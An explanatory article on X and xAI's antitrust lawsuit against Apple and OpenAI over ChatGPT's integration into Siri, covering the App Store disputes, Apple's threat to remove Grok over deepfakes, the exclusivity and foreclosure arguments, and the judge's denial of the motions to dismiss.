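# Apple's threat to remove Grok and xAI's antitrust lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

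## Who are the parties, and what does Apple control on the iPhone?

In August 2025 two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They sued over Apple's decision to put OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, into the iPhone and over the way Apple runs its App Store. In January 2026, while the suit was pending, Apple privately warned xAI that it could remove xAI's chatbot, Grok, from the App Store because of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images of real people made or altered with AI without their consent. The warning became public in April 2026. In September the Musk companies dropped their claims against Apple under a confidential settlement and kept those against OpenAI. As of 26 November 2026, a jury was due to hear the remaining claims in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that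 relied on Reuters.

### The companies

Apple designs the iPhone, writes its operating system, iOS, and runs the App Store, where users download apps. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015. Musk left its board in 2018, and OpenAI began to set up a for-profit business in 2019. Musk started xAI in 2023. Its main product, Grok, answers questions and generates images, and competes with ChatGPT. X Corp runs X, the social network that used to be Twitter. People can use Grok in its own app or inside X, so Apple's decisions about either app affect how iPhone users reach Grok.

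In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network, X, in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, and in February 2026 xAI became a subsidiary of his rocket company, SpaceX, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the time of the SpaceX deal, a holding company called XAI Holdings owned both the AI business and the social network. It had billions of dollars of debt, and regulators were already looking into the sexualized images that Grok had spread, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). The two plaintiffs, xAI and X, had come under common ownership about five months before they sued, and a win for either would benefit largely the same shareholders.

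On 6 May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and would "just be SpaceXAI", a label for SpaceX's AI products (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). Court papers from before and after that date therefore use different names for the same business. A brief that OpenAI (2026) filed on 2 February lists the plaintiffs as X Corp. and X.AI LLC, but by November the case was called X Corp and SpaceXAI v OpenAI. The case number, 4:25-cv-00914-P, and the judge, Mark Pittman, stayed the same.

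Several other lawsuits involve the same companies. Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that it had abandoned its founding purpose of benefiting humanity, and a jury in Oakland, California, found against him in May 2026. xAI separately accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. A court dismissed that case twice, and in July 2026 OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

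Days before that request, Apple had sued OpenAI. Apple claims that OpenAI worked with former Apple employees to take trade secrets and used them to get its own consumer devices ready sooner, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*. OpenAI had recruited Apple's former designer Jony Ive for a project to build an AI device. Liedtke (2025) noted in *Musk sues Apple and OpenAI* that many analysts believe such a device could eventually challenge the iPhone. From July to September 2026, Apple and OpenAI were therefore co-defendants in Fort Worth while Apple was suing OpenAI in a separate case.

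### Apple's three powers

Apple decides whether a chatbot's app may be in the App Store, how prominently the store displays it, and whether the iPhone comes with the chatbot built into Siri, Apple's voice assistant. It makes these decisions through different procedures, and some decisions do more damage than others to a developer who loses out.

Developers must submit each app and update to Apple for approval. Apple's staff check it against the App Store Review Guidelines, the company's rules for apps, and may approve it, reject it or later remove it. In the United States, the App Store is the only ordinary way to get an app onto an iPhone, so a developer cannot simply sell through another store. Removal stops new downloads and updates. Copies already on people's phones generally keep working, at least for a time, and people can still use a chatbot in the phone's browser if it has a website.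 Rejecting a single update is a milder step because the old version stays in the store while the developer fixes the new one.

**Ranking and featuring.** The App Store has automatic charts, such as the list of top free apps, which Apple's software compiles largely from download figures, and lists and recommendations that Apple's editors choose by hand. If Apple rigged a chart, the published order should differ from the one the download figures would produce, and Apple's internal data could settle the question. Leaving an app off an editors' list doesn't prove tampering, because those lists are openly a matter of choice, so a developer would have to argue about the editors' reasons and how many downloads such a list brings. Liedtke reported that two other AI apps, DeepSeek and Perplexity, had each held first place in the store's AI rankings at times, at least in some countries, after the ChatGPT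 deal became public. That weakens any claim that Apple kept ChatGPT permanently in first place, but it doesn't rule out smaller manipulation of the rankings and has no bearing on the editors' lists.

Apple also chooses which outside chatbot, if any, Siri can consult. Users come across that chatbot while using the phone's own features, so it doesn't need to be downloaded or to rank in the App Store charts. However popular a rival is, it can't get this access unless Apple agrees and Apple's engineers build the connection. A chatbot without this access can still be in the App Store, as Grok was throughout the period when ChatGPT was the only chatbot that had it.

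In January 2026, Apple used its power over which apps the App Store admits to threaten Grok with removal. The lawsuit is mainly about ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone. Liedtke described its crux as Apple's decision to use ChatGPT as an "answer engine" for requests that the iPhone's own technology could not satisfy. X and xAI also allege that Apple uses the App Store to manipulate the market, as Curriden reported for the Texas Lawbook, and that the deal with OpenAI gave Apple a reason to push ChatGPT up the rankings. Whether Apple had sound grounds for threatening Grok over deepfakes is a separate question from whether its deal with OpenAI was lawful.

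### The ChatGPT arrangement of June 2024

Apple announced the ChatGPT integration on 10 June 2024 at its annual developer conference, together with Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features. Apple's own models handle most tasks in Apple Intelligence. They run on the device when they can, and on Apple's servers when a request needs more computing power. ChatGPT is an addition for requests that Apple's models can't handle.

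According to Apple (2024), when ChatGPT might help with a question to Siri, Siri asks the user's permission before sending ChatGPT the question and any accompanying document or photo. Siri then presents the answer itself, so the user never opens another app. ChatGPT also works inside Apple's Writing Tools, where it can draft text and make images to go with it. The integration reached users in December 2024, initially only in US English, and required an iPhone 15 Pro or later, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later. At launch it was free and required no account, though ChatGPT subscribers could connect theirs to use their paid features.

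In their later lawsuit, the Musk companies argue, among other things, that the iPhone supplies OpenAI with valuable data that Grok cannot get. Under the published privacy terms, this can be true only for users who connect a ChatGPT account, because their requests fall under ChatGPT's ordinary data policies. For other users, Apple promised to hide IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device's internet connection, and OpenAI (2024) announced that it would not store their requests. OpenAI cannot train a later model on requests it has not kept. The number of users who have connected an account is not public.

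Neither company published the contract. What outsiders know of the money comes mostly from Gurman (2024), in *Apple isn't paying OpenAI to use ChatGPT*, who relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. According to them:

- Apple pays OpenAI nothing. It regarded the exposure on hundreds of millions of devices as worth at least as much to OpenAI as cash.
- Neither side expected meaningful revenue at the outset. OpenAI could gain by turning free users into subscribers, at $20 a month and up, and Apple traditionally takes a cut of subscriptions that people buy through an app on its devices.
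- Apple hoped eventually to strike deals that would give it a share of what chatbots earn on its platforms, partly because it feared that chatbots would eat into the billions it receives from Google for search.

OpenAI also took on the cost of the computing behind every answer, so it pays more when iPhone owners use the service more. The deal made sense for OpenAI mainly as a way to reach people, which is also why a competitor would mind being left out.

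Accounts differ on whether the deal was exclusive, which matters a good deal to the legal case. Gurman wrote in June 2024 that it was not. He reported that Apple was already discussing Google's Gemini as a second option, which he expected to be in place by the end of that year, and that it had also held talks with Anthropic. But in August 2025 Liedtke described the arrangement as "currently an exclusive partnership". Constantin (2026) reported in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that Apple and OpenAI have maintained it was never exclusive. The most likely explanation is that Apple was free to add other chatbots but did not do so for more than a year. The law may treat that differently from a contract that forbids other chatbots.

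Musk objected within hours of the announcement. He wrote on X that if Apple integrated OpenAI at the level of the operating system, "Apple devices will be banned at my companies". He called the integration an "unacceptable security violation" and added that visitors would have to leave their Apple devices at the door, Tech.co reported. In its February 2026 brief, OpenAI cited the threat as a sign that Musk was probably expecting a lawsuit from that day on. The post is weak evidence for that, because Musk gave security as his reason for opposing the integration and mentioned neither competition nor a court. He made the antitrust accusation fourteen months later, in a post about the App Store's rankings.

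### Timeline of the two disputes

| Date | ChatGPT deal and lawsuit | Grok and the App Store's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | Apple and OpenAI announce the integration; Musk threatens to ban Apple devices | |
| 11 August 2025 | Musk accuses Apple of an "unequivocal antitrust violation" and promises legal action | |
| 25 August 2025 | X and xAI sue Apple and OpenAI | |
| January 2026 | The suit is pending | Apple privately warns xAI that it could remove Grok |
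| April 2026 | The suit is pending | The warning becomes public |
| July 2026 | Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets, in a separate case | |
| 14 September 2026 | News breaks that X and xAI are dropping their claims against Apple | |
| March 2027 | Planned jury trial of the claims against OpenAI | |

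## What do X and xAI accuse Apple and OpenAI of doing?

X and xAI accuse Apple and OpenAI of making an exclusive deal that protects Apple's monopoly in smartphones and OpenAI's in chatbots. They argue that ChatGPT receives requests from iPhone users that no rival can get. They also argue that Apple benefits when rivals are weak, because a strong one might build software that makes iPhones easier to replace. They separately accuse Apple of holding back competing apps in the App Store, the subject of Musk's first public complaints.

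### Musk's posts of 11 August 2025

Late on Monday 11 August, Musk asked Apple in a post on X why it refused to put X or Grok in the App Store's "Must Have" section, which Apple's editors compile. He wrote that X was the top news app in the world and Grok the fifth most popular app overall, and asked, "Are you playing politics?" He then wrote that Apple was making it "impossible for any AI company besides OpenAI to reach #1" in the charts and that xAI would take "immediate legal action". He gave no further details, according to Fortune's *Musk says he’s suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025). Apple replied that the App Store was "fair and free of bias" and that experts chose its curated lists using objective criteria.

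The app rankings did little to support Musk's claim. ChatGPT was first among free iPhone apps in the United States, with Grok fifth and Google's Gemini 57th. But ChatGPT also led the rankings in Google's Play Store, Insurance Journal's *Musk Says xAI to Take Legal Action Against Apple* (2025) reported. Its lead in both stores was probably due to demand for the app. Users of X also pointed out to Musk that DeepSeek had briefly held the top spot earlier in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Apple and OpenAI over alleged anticompetitive practices* (2025), so his claim was false as he worded it.

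Musk's complaint that Grok never appeared on the "Must Have" list is stronger. Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025) noted that ChatGPT frequently did. It is fair to ask why editors would leave out the fifth most popular free app, though they may have criteria other than popularity.

### How one integration could weaken every other chatbot

Two weeks later, on 25 August, the companies sued. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is 61 pages long, and its main subject is ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone. The argument has five steps:

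1. Apple has made ChatGPT the only chatbot that works inside the iPhone's own features, under an arrangement with OpenAI that excludes others.
2. ChatGPT therefore receives prompts, the questions and instructions that people give a chatbot, that rivals have no chance to receive.
3. Developers use prompts to improve their chatbots. A better chatbot attracts more users, who supply more prompts.
4. Rivals such as Grok miss out on this loop, so they improve more slowly and OpenAI keeps its lead.
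5. Weaker chatbots delay "super apps", which could take over much of what a smartphone does, so Apple keeps its lead too.

X and xAI overstate the first step of their argument. They write that iPhone owners who want a chatbot for "key tasks" have "no choice" but ChatGPT, and that Apple and OpenAI "force" it on Texans who switch on Apple Intelligence. An iPhone owner can decline Siri's offer of ChatGPT or open the Grok app instead, but in August 2025 Siri could not pass a question to Grok. The lawsuit needs only that narrower claim. X and xAI also quote an OpenAI strategy document: "Users should be able to pick their AI assistant." The line is awkward for OpenAI, but it is not evidence of a contract term that shuts rivals out.

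For the second step, X and xAI cite billions of prompts from hundreds of millions of iPhones. But only newer iPhones have the integration, and Apple's own models handle most requests, so the total number of Siri requests is a poor guide to how many reach OpenAI. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' arithmetic.

Prompts can improve a chatbot because they show its developer what people ask for. When a user rephrases a question or corrects an answer, the developer can also see where the chatbot failed and train the next version on those examples. On the iPhone, though, OpenAI can learn this way only from users who have connected a ChatGPT account. X and xAI also allege that without the deal, more people would use their apps, and the extra revenue would speed up their work.

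That argument needs evidence that the integration took users away from Grok. One test would be to compare owners of iPhones that have the integration with owners of slightly older iPhones that do not. If X and xAI are right, Grok should have lost far more users in the first group than in the second after December 2024, when ChatGPT arrived in Siri. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who buy the newest phones may also choose different apps.

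X and xAI argue that the deal helps OpenAI keep its dominant position. By their own account, OpenAI became dominant soon after ChatGPT came out in 2022, well before the integration, so the deal cannot explain how it got ahead. Keeping a dominant position can be illegal if a company does it by shutting out competitors.

### Super apps and the threat to Apple

A super app is a single app that combines the functions of many, such as messaging, payments, shopping and entertainment. The usual example is WeChat in China. X and xAI are trying to build their own super apps and expect generative AI to power them.

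X and xAI argue that super apps make it easier for iPhone owners to switch to another brand. Someone who relies on Apple's messaging, payments and other services gives up a lot by switching, but someone who does nearly everything inside a super app gives up much less, because the same app runs on a cheaper phone. Apple would then have to cut its prices or add better features to keep that customer. X and xAI allege that Apple worked with OpenAI to avoid this.

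X Corp. and xAI cite Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, as evidence of Apple's fear. They write that Cue has expressed worries that AI might do to the iPhone what the iPhone did to Nokia's handsets. By their account, Cue was worried about AI in general, so this is weak evidence that Apple set out to hold back super apps in particular.

In March 2024, the US Justice Department also argued that super apps threaten Apple, when it sued the company for monopolizing smartphones. In a similar case in 2001, a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by hindering Netscape's web browser. Netscape didn't sell an operating system, but programs that ran in a browser could have made Windows less necessary. However, Netscape's browser was already widely used when Microsoft acted against it, whereas no American app had anything like WeChat's range in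 2025.

The super-app theory also solves a legal problem for X and xAI. An antitrust plaintiff normally has to be a competitor or a customer in the market where competition was harmed, and neither company makes phones. Their super-app plans connect them to the smartphone market.

But if Apple fears super apps, helping ChatGPT is an odd choice. ChatGPT has the most users of any chatbot, so it may be the most likely to become a super app. X and xAI answer that OpenAI, once protected from competition, will invest less in chatbots that could become super apps. That explanation works only if Apple counted on OpenAI slowing down.

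### The two markets

To prove a monopoly, a plaintiff has to define a market, meaning the set of products that buyers treat as reasonable substitutes. X and xAI say Apple has 65 percent of the American smartphone market. They say OpenAI has at least 80 percent of the American market for generative AI chatbots, and Grok has no more than a few percent. Courts rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than half of a market and do so more readily when it has more than about 70 percent, so Apple can dispute that it has a monopoly more easily than OpenAI can.

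OpenAI's market share depends on how the court defines the market. If people treat ordinary web search as a substitute for a chatbot, the market is larger and OpenAI's share is smaller. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Texas, was strict about market definition in a January 2026 case. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026) describes the case, in which Endure Industries accused Vizient, which runs a purchasing group for hospitals, of exclusive dealing. (Gibson Dunn is a law firm that has clients in several of the disputes it reviews.) Endure lost because the market it proposed covered only sales through such groups, although nearly 30 percent of hospitals had left them to buy directly from suppliers. The court also repeated a general rule that a single company's brand cannot be a market unless customers are locked into it.

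That rule is one reason it made sense for X and xAI to define a national market for all chatbots. In a market for chatbots inside Siri, ChatGPT's share would have been 100 percent, but a court would probably have rejected such a narrow definition. The wider market is easier to defend, but it makes the next part of the case harder because X and xAI have to show that the Siri deal matters to chatbot use as a whole, including on websites, on Android phones and inside X.

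### When an exclusive deal breaks the law

An exclusive dealing arrangement keeps one party from dealing with the other's rivals. Here it would keep Apple from building a ChatGPT competitor into the iPhone. Apple denies that any such agreement exists, according to MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025).

Exclusive deals are common, and most are legal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, gives the example of a large store that turns away a small maker of computer monitors because it has agreed to sell only a competitor's. That is usually lawful as long as customers can buy the small company's monitors elsewhere. The competitor may have paid to train the store's sales staff, and could reasonably object if they used that training to sell another brand.

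The risk is greater when a dominant company has exclusive contracts with the outlets its rivals need. The FTC describes a case in which a maker of artificial teeth had at least 75 percent of the market and exclusive contracts with key dealers, which effectively kept smaller rivals' teeth out of dental laboratories. The agency considers harm more likely when a contract lasts a long time and covers many outlets, and when few other outlets remain.

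The length of Apple's contract with OpenAI is not public. The contract covers only the iPhone's own features, though the iPhone is the country's most popular brand of phone. xAI can still offer Grok through the App Store, on Android, on the web and inside X. This is a weak point in the case, because the makers of artificial teeth had no comparable way around the dealers.

Lawyers measure the problem by foreclosure, the share of a market that the challenged arrangement closes to rivals. If, hypothetically, Americans sent chatbots 100 prompts a day and ten went through Siri, even a perfectly exclusive deal would foreclose at most 10 percent of the market. Apple's 65 percent share of smartphones would overstate foreclosure because iPhone owners also use chatbots through apps and websites. In cases about agreements, courts have usually looked for foreclosure of roughly 40 percent or more, though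 they may accept less when the defendant is a monopolist. X and xAI allege only that they lost a "significant number" of prompts, but argue that the damage goes beyond the lost prompts themselves because chatbots benefit from scale.

### The counts

The federal counts come under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law. Counts nine and ten come under its Texas counterpart. The table groups all the counts by the type of wrongdoing alleged.

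| Legal ground | Whom it concerns | What X and xAI must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1: agreement in restraint of trade | Apple and OpenAI | The companies made an agreement, and it harmed competition more than it helped |
| Sherman Act, Section 2: monopolization | Apple in smartphones, OpenAI in chatbots | The company has monopoly power, and gained or kept it by shutting out rivals |
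| Sherman Act, Section 2: attempted monopolization | Apple in smartphones, OpenAI in chatbots | The company tried to shut out rivals, meant to gain a monopoly and came dangerously close |
| Sherman Act, Section 2: conspiracy to monopolize | Apple and OpenAI together | The companies agreed to create or protect a monopoly, intended that result and acted on the plan |
| Count nine: Texas Business and Commerce Code, section 15.05(a) | Apple and OpenAI | Much the same as Section 1 |
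| Count ten: Texas Business and Commerce Code, section 15.05(b) | Apple and OpenAI | Much the same as Section 2 |

Section 1's wording covers every contract in restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court decided long ago that only unreasonable restraints are illegal, according to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws. Judges assess exclusive dealing under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the deal harmed competition. The defendants can respond by pointing to its benefits, for instance that iPhone owners got a capable chatbot at no charge. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive arrangement, such as a menu from which users choose a chatbot, would have achieved the same benefits.

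Section 2 is about monopolies. Violating it can be a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation under the U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023), but only the government can prosecute, and this is a civil suit. A company may lawfully have a monopoly if it won it with a better product. So besides proving that OpenAI has 80 percent of the market, X and xAI have to show that it protected that share by unfair means. The Apple deal is their main example.

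The attempted monopolization claim is a fallback. If a jury decided that a 65 percent share of smartphones fell just short of a monopoly, Apple could still be liable for trying to get one. The conspiracy claim is harder to prove because it requires a shared purpose. OpenAI had its own reasons to want access to iPhone users, and X and xAI would need evidence that OpenAI also meant to protect Apple's position in smartphones.

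Texas's exclusive-dealing provision, section 15.05(c), applies only to goods, and ChatGPT is a service. Counts nine and ten instead use the state's general bans on restraint of trade and monopolization. The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* requires judges to interpret these bans in harmony with federal case law, so the Texas counts will probably succeed or fail with the federal ones.

### Antitrust injury

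A private plaintiff must also show antitrust injury, which is harm caused by reduced competition. Losing business isn't enough. If Apple chose ChatGPT only because it was better or cheaper, xAI's loss of potential users wouldn't qualify, because it would be a result of competition.

Two rulings from early 2026 show how demanding this can be. In January the Fifth Circuit rejected a suit by a Mississippi pharmacy that Caremark, a drug benefits manager, had left out of its network. Gibson Dunn quoted the court as saying the pharmacy had alleged "harm to a competitor, not harm to consumers". Grok's exclusion from Siri clearly resembles the pharmacy's. In March a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas dismissed X's suit accusing advertisers of a boycott, because X had not plausibly alleged that they restrained competition. The Apple case is pending in the same district.

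X and xAI allege that Apple and OpenAI harmed consumers. They claim that people have less choice and get chatbots with fewer features, and that iPhone buyers pay more than they would if super apps made it easy to switch to another phone. Less choice inside Siri is the easiest of these harms to show. The claim about phone prices is much more speculative, because it depends on whether super apps would have succeeded without the deal between Apple and OpenAI.

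### The App Store allegations

X and xAI allege that Apple ranks competing chatbots and super apps lower in the App Store and delays its review of the two companies' apps, including updates to Grok. They say this reduces downloads of their products.

X Corp. and xAI begin their introduction with the integration and its effects, and turn to the App Store only in the twelfth paragraph, with the words "Worse still". This order suggests that the App Store is not the first focus of the lawsuit, although SiliconANGLE described it that way.

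The legal claims depend even more heavily on the integration. The deal between Apple and OpenAI is the agreement that Section 1 requires, and it is the main way OpenAI allegedly protected its monopoly. Apple alone controls rankings and app reviews. They could support the claim that Apple monopolized smartphones and suggest a motive to favour OpenAI, but they do little to prove that OpenAI broke the law. If a jury rejected every App Store allegation, the theory about prompts would still stand. Without the integration, the case would be a much smaller dispute over how Apple treats certain apps.

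The App Store allegations also need different evidence. Apple's records would show when xAI submitted each Grok update, how long the review took and whether ChatGPT updates went through faster. A long delay could be innocent if the update broke the App Store Review Guidelines. These questions have mattered less to the lawsuit since X and xAI dropped their claims against Apple.

### What X and xAI asked for

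X and xAI asked for a jury trial, billions of dollars in damages, and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. An order against exclusivity would not by itself put Grok into Siri.

Calculating damages would require an estimate of how many more people would have used Grok, and paid for it, without the deal. Federal law automatically triples damages for a successful antitrust plaintiff. Texas law triples them only if the conduct was "willful or flagrant", and it bars a plaintiff that has won federal damages from collecting again for substantially the same conduct. If a court found the Texas claims groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass, it would have to make X and xAI pay the defendants' reasonable legal fees.

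## How did Apple and OpenAI answer, and what did the judge decide?

Apple and OpenAI each filed a motion to dismiss on 30 September 2025, arguing that the complaint, even if true, stated no valid claim. X and xAI defended their complaint in October, and the defendants replied on 4 November. On 13 November Judge Mark Pittman denied both motions in an order of a few sentences.

### Is the deal exclusive?

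Apple's main defence was that its agreement with OpenAI was "expressly not exclusive" and that it was widely known to be planning to add other chatbots, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). This had some public support, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had spoken earlier that year about talks with Apple (MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*). OpenAI argued that materials in X and xAI's own complaint contradicted their claim that the agreement was exclusive (MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025)).

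By OpenAI's account, X and xAI argued in their brief that what the agreement says is "legally irrelevant", and that it was enough to allege that no other chatbot is built into iOS and that Apple has so far declined to integrate certain others. OpenAI replied that this is not the law, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025). Apple told the judge that no court had ever accepted such a theory, and that every case X and xAI cited involved agreements that demanded exclusivity "expressly or in practice", MLex reported.

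The words "or in practice" may still give X and xAI an argument. Courts can treat a contract as exclusive if it allows a company to deal with rivals but makes doing so very expensive, for example by taking away a large discount. But Apple reportedly pays OpenAI nothing, so it has no discount to lose. X and xAI would need to find some other pressure on Apple, such as a right for OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT if Apple added a competitor.

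Without any such pressure, Apple may have decided by itself to wait. That would badly damage the Section 1 claim, which requires an agreement between two companies. Apple's refusals of other chatbots are consistent with a secret understanding with OpenAI, but equally consistent with Apple thinking the other products weren't ready. The contract and the two companies' messages about it could show which explanation is right, but X and xAI had little access to either when they wrote the complaint.

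### May Apple choose one partner first?

Apple told the court that "choosing one partner first is not unlawful," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. Apple said the lawsuit would bar it from working with OpenAI unless it worked with every other chatbot company at the same time, regardless of product quality, safety or commercial terms.

Some news reports presented this description of Apple's as the plaintiffs' position. Lovejoy's *Apple asks judge to dismiss absurd AI claim by Elon Musk* called the idea "patently absurd", and heise's *Competition at the top of the charts* attributed Apple's wording to X. The complaint objects more narrowly to an exclusive arrangement, which adding one more chatbot to Siri might have ended.

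Still, Apple identified a real problem with the plaintiffs' reply. If the absence of other chatbots is enough to prove that a deal is exclusive, then any company that adds suppliers one at a time has an exclusive deal with the first until it signs the second. American antitrust law generally lets even a dominant company choose its partners, so X and xAI need a way to distinguish a deal that lets one supplier start first from a deal that shuts out its rivals.

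The length of the delay could help xAI's case. When Apple filed its motion, ChatGPT had been the only chatbot in Siri for more than nine months. Gurman had expected Gemini to arrive by the end of 2024, but it had not. The delay is suspicious if Apple had a second integration ready and held it back, but much less so if the engineering or the negotiations were slow. Apple announced an AI partnership with Google in January 2026, after Pittman had ruled.

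### Does it matter that people can use Grok elsewhere?

Apple pointed out that iPhone owners can reach other chatbots through apps and browsers, and that X and Grok rank high in the App Store's charts. OpenAI likewise said that users can freely get all of ChatGPT's competitors. X and xAI argue, in heise's summary, that people who already have a chatbot in Siri are less interested in downloading another.

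A court had recently accepted a similar theory about web search. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. People could switch to another search engine in their phone's settings, but few did. Mehta found that about half of American searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts. So the lawsuit doesn't fail just because Grok is easy to download.

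The ChatGPT deal is much less restrictive than Google's search deal with Apple. Google's contracts required Apple to make Google the default search engine, so searches typed into the iPhone's browser went straight to Google, whereas Siri asks before using ChatGPT. Google also paid Apple billions of dollars a year, which gave Apple a strong reason to keep competitors out. X and xAI therefore need evidence that the ChatGPT integration affects a large share of chatbot use.

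### How many prompts does the deal close to rivals?

X and xAI did not know how many prompts reach ChatGPT through Siri. Their complaint gave an upper limit: the deal could hand OpenAI up to 55 percent of the prompts that people might send to chatbots. OpenAI worked out in its motion how they had apparently reached this number, as Ars Technica reported. They seem to have taken an estimate that Siri receives 1.5 billion requests a day worldwide, and divided it by an estimate that people sent chatbots 2.7 billion prompts a day in 2024:

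1.5 billion ÷ 2.7 billion = 0.556, or a little over 55 percent

OpenAI said the sum fails for several reasons:

- Only newer iPhones have the integration, and their owners have to opt in.
- OpenAI can train its models only on prompts from people who have also connected a ChatGPT account.
- The total of 2.7 billion was a year old, although the complaint itself describes chatbot use as growing exponentially.

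Apple added that Siri doesn't pass every request to ChatGPT, even on a new phone whose owner has opted in. Setting a timer, for example, doesn't require a chatbot. This objection weakens the estimate the most, because Apple's own models handle most requests.

The calculation also has a simpler flaw. Its total of 2.7 billion prompts a day in 2024 can include hardly any from Siri, which began passing questions to ChatGPT only that December. If all 1.5 billion daily Siri requests became ChatGPT prompts, the total would rise to 4.2 billion and Siri's share would be 36 percent. On these figures, the deal could not reach the 40 percent that courts have usually looked for. Reaching that share would take 1.8 billion Siri requests a day.

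A more realistic estimate needs three further numbers: the share of Siri requests that come from compatible devices (*d*), the share of those that come from people who have switched ChatGPT on (*u*), and the share of those that Siri hands to ChatGPT (*h*). With *p* for the number of prompts that reach ChatGPT through Siri each day, in billions:

*p* = 1.5 × *d* × *u* × *h*

share of all chatbot prompts = *p* ÷ (2.7 + *p*)

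Apple and OpenAI have not published *d*, *u* or *h*. The table uses invented values to show how quickly the result falls. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Prompts a day through Siri | Share of all chatbot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every Siri request goes to ChatGPT | 1.5 billion | 36% |
| A quarter of requests come from compatible devices | 375 million | 12% |
| Half of those come from people who have switched ChatGPT on | 188 million | 6.5% |
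| Siri hands over one in ten of those | 19 million | 0.7% |

If Siri handed over half of the eligible requests instead of a tenth, the share would rise from 0.7 percent to 3.4 percent. If Siri still handed over a tenth but people sent twice as many prompts to chatbots elsewhere as in 2024, the share would fall to about 0.35 percent.

Some corrections would help X and xAI. Their lawsuit concerns the American chatbot market, but both of their numbers are global. iPhones are much more common in the United States than in most of the world, so Siri's share of prompts could be higher there than it is worldwide. OpenAI's point about connected accounts matters less here, because xAI loses the chance to answer a prompt whether or not OpenAI can train on it, though it does weaken the argument that the deal helps ChatGPT improve faster than its competitors.

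The prompts that Apple's deal with OpenAI could have taken from competitors are mostly those that went to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's records should show how many there were. X and xAI could defend the 1.5 billion figure as a measure of opportunity, since people might send Grok many questions that Apple's own models answer today if Apple opened Siri fully. But Grok is kept from those questions by Apple's decision to answer most of them itself, which the deal didn't cause.

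### Did the deal harm X and xAI?

OpenAI argued that X and xAI had no standing, or legal right to sue, because they had shown only speculative harm from "certain features on certain iPhones". Apple called the claims "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors.

That description fits the smartphone claim fairly well. The claim depends on four things being true: the deal slowed Grok's development, this held back Musk's super app, the app would otherwise have succeeded, and its success would have pushed Apple to cut iPhone prices. Even if each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only about 24 percent.

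The chatbot claim concerns Siri, which can pass questions to ChatGPT but not to Grok, so xAI has no chance to compete for that use. X and xAI still have to show that the loss was large and came from reduced competition. Perlman (2025) reported in *X Defends Antitrust Case Over Apple's Deal With OpenAI* that X and xAI told the court in October that Apple and OpenAI were trying to preserve their monopolies.

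In *Apple Asks Judge To Dismiss Elon Musk's xAI Lawsuit*, BGR argued that innovation was "hardly lacking", since new AI features appeared every week, and expected the judge to dismiss the case. But innovation might have been even faster without the deal.

### OpenAI's charge of harassment

On the day Musk filed the lawsuit, OpenAI had called it part of his pattern of harassment (Liedtke, 2025, *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition*). In its motion, OpenAI accused him of waging "a campaign of lawfare", the use of lawsuits as a weapon, while investing billions in a competing AI company. It said the plaintiffs wanted "to give their business grievance a legal patina".

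Musk was also suing OpenAI in California at the time and stood to gain from anything that slowed the company down, so the accusation is believable. But it doesn't help much with a motion to dismiss, because a rival with bad motives can still have a valid antitrust claim. Companies that bring antitrust suits are often the defendant's competitors, and they usually want to take business from it. The accusation could matter more at the end of the case, if OpenAI won and asked X and xAI to pay its legal fees under the Texas law on groundless suits brought in bad faith.

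### Could only ChatGPT reach first place?

In August 2025 Musk claimed that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in the App Store. At least two of OpenAI's competitors did so while ChatGPT was the only chatbot in Siri.

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, reached first place in January 2025, according to BGR's *Judge Rules xAI's Lawsuit Against Apple Can Continue*. That was about a month after ChatGPT arrived in Siri and seven months before Musk's post. Google's Gemini reached first place after the post. It ranked 57th among free iPhone apps in the United States in mid-August, but by the week of Apple's motion it had been the top free app for nearly two weeks. BGR and heise both attribute the rise to Nano Banana, Google's new tool for creating and editing images.

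DeepSeek is better evidence against Musk than Gemini because it reached first place in January, before he sued. Gemini rose after the lawsuit, when Apple knew that lawyers would examine its charts, so a determined critic could say that Apple had begun to behave more carefully. Perplexity, an AI search app, also reached first place, but perhaps only in some countries, and the lawsuit concerns the American market.

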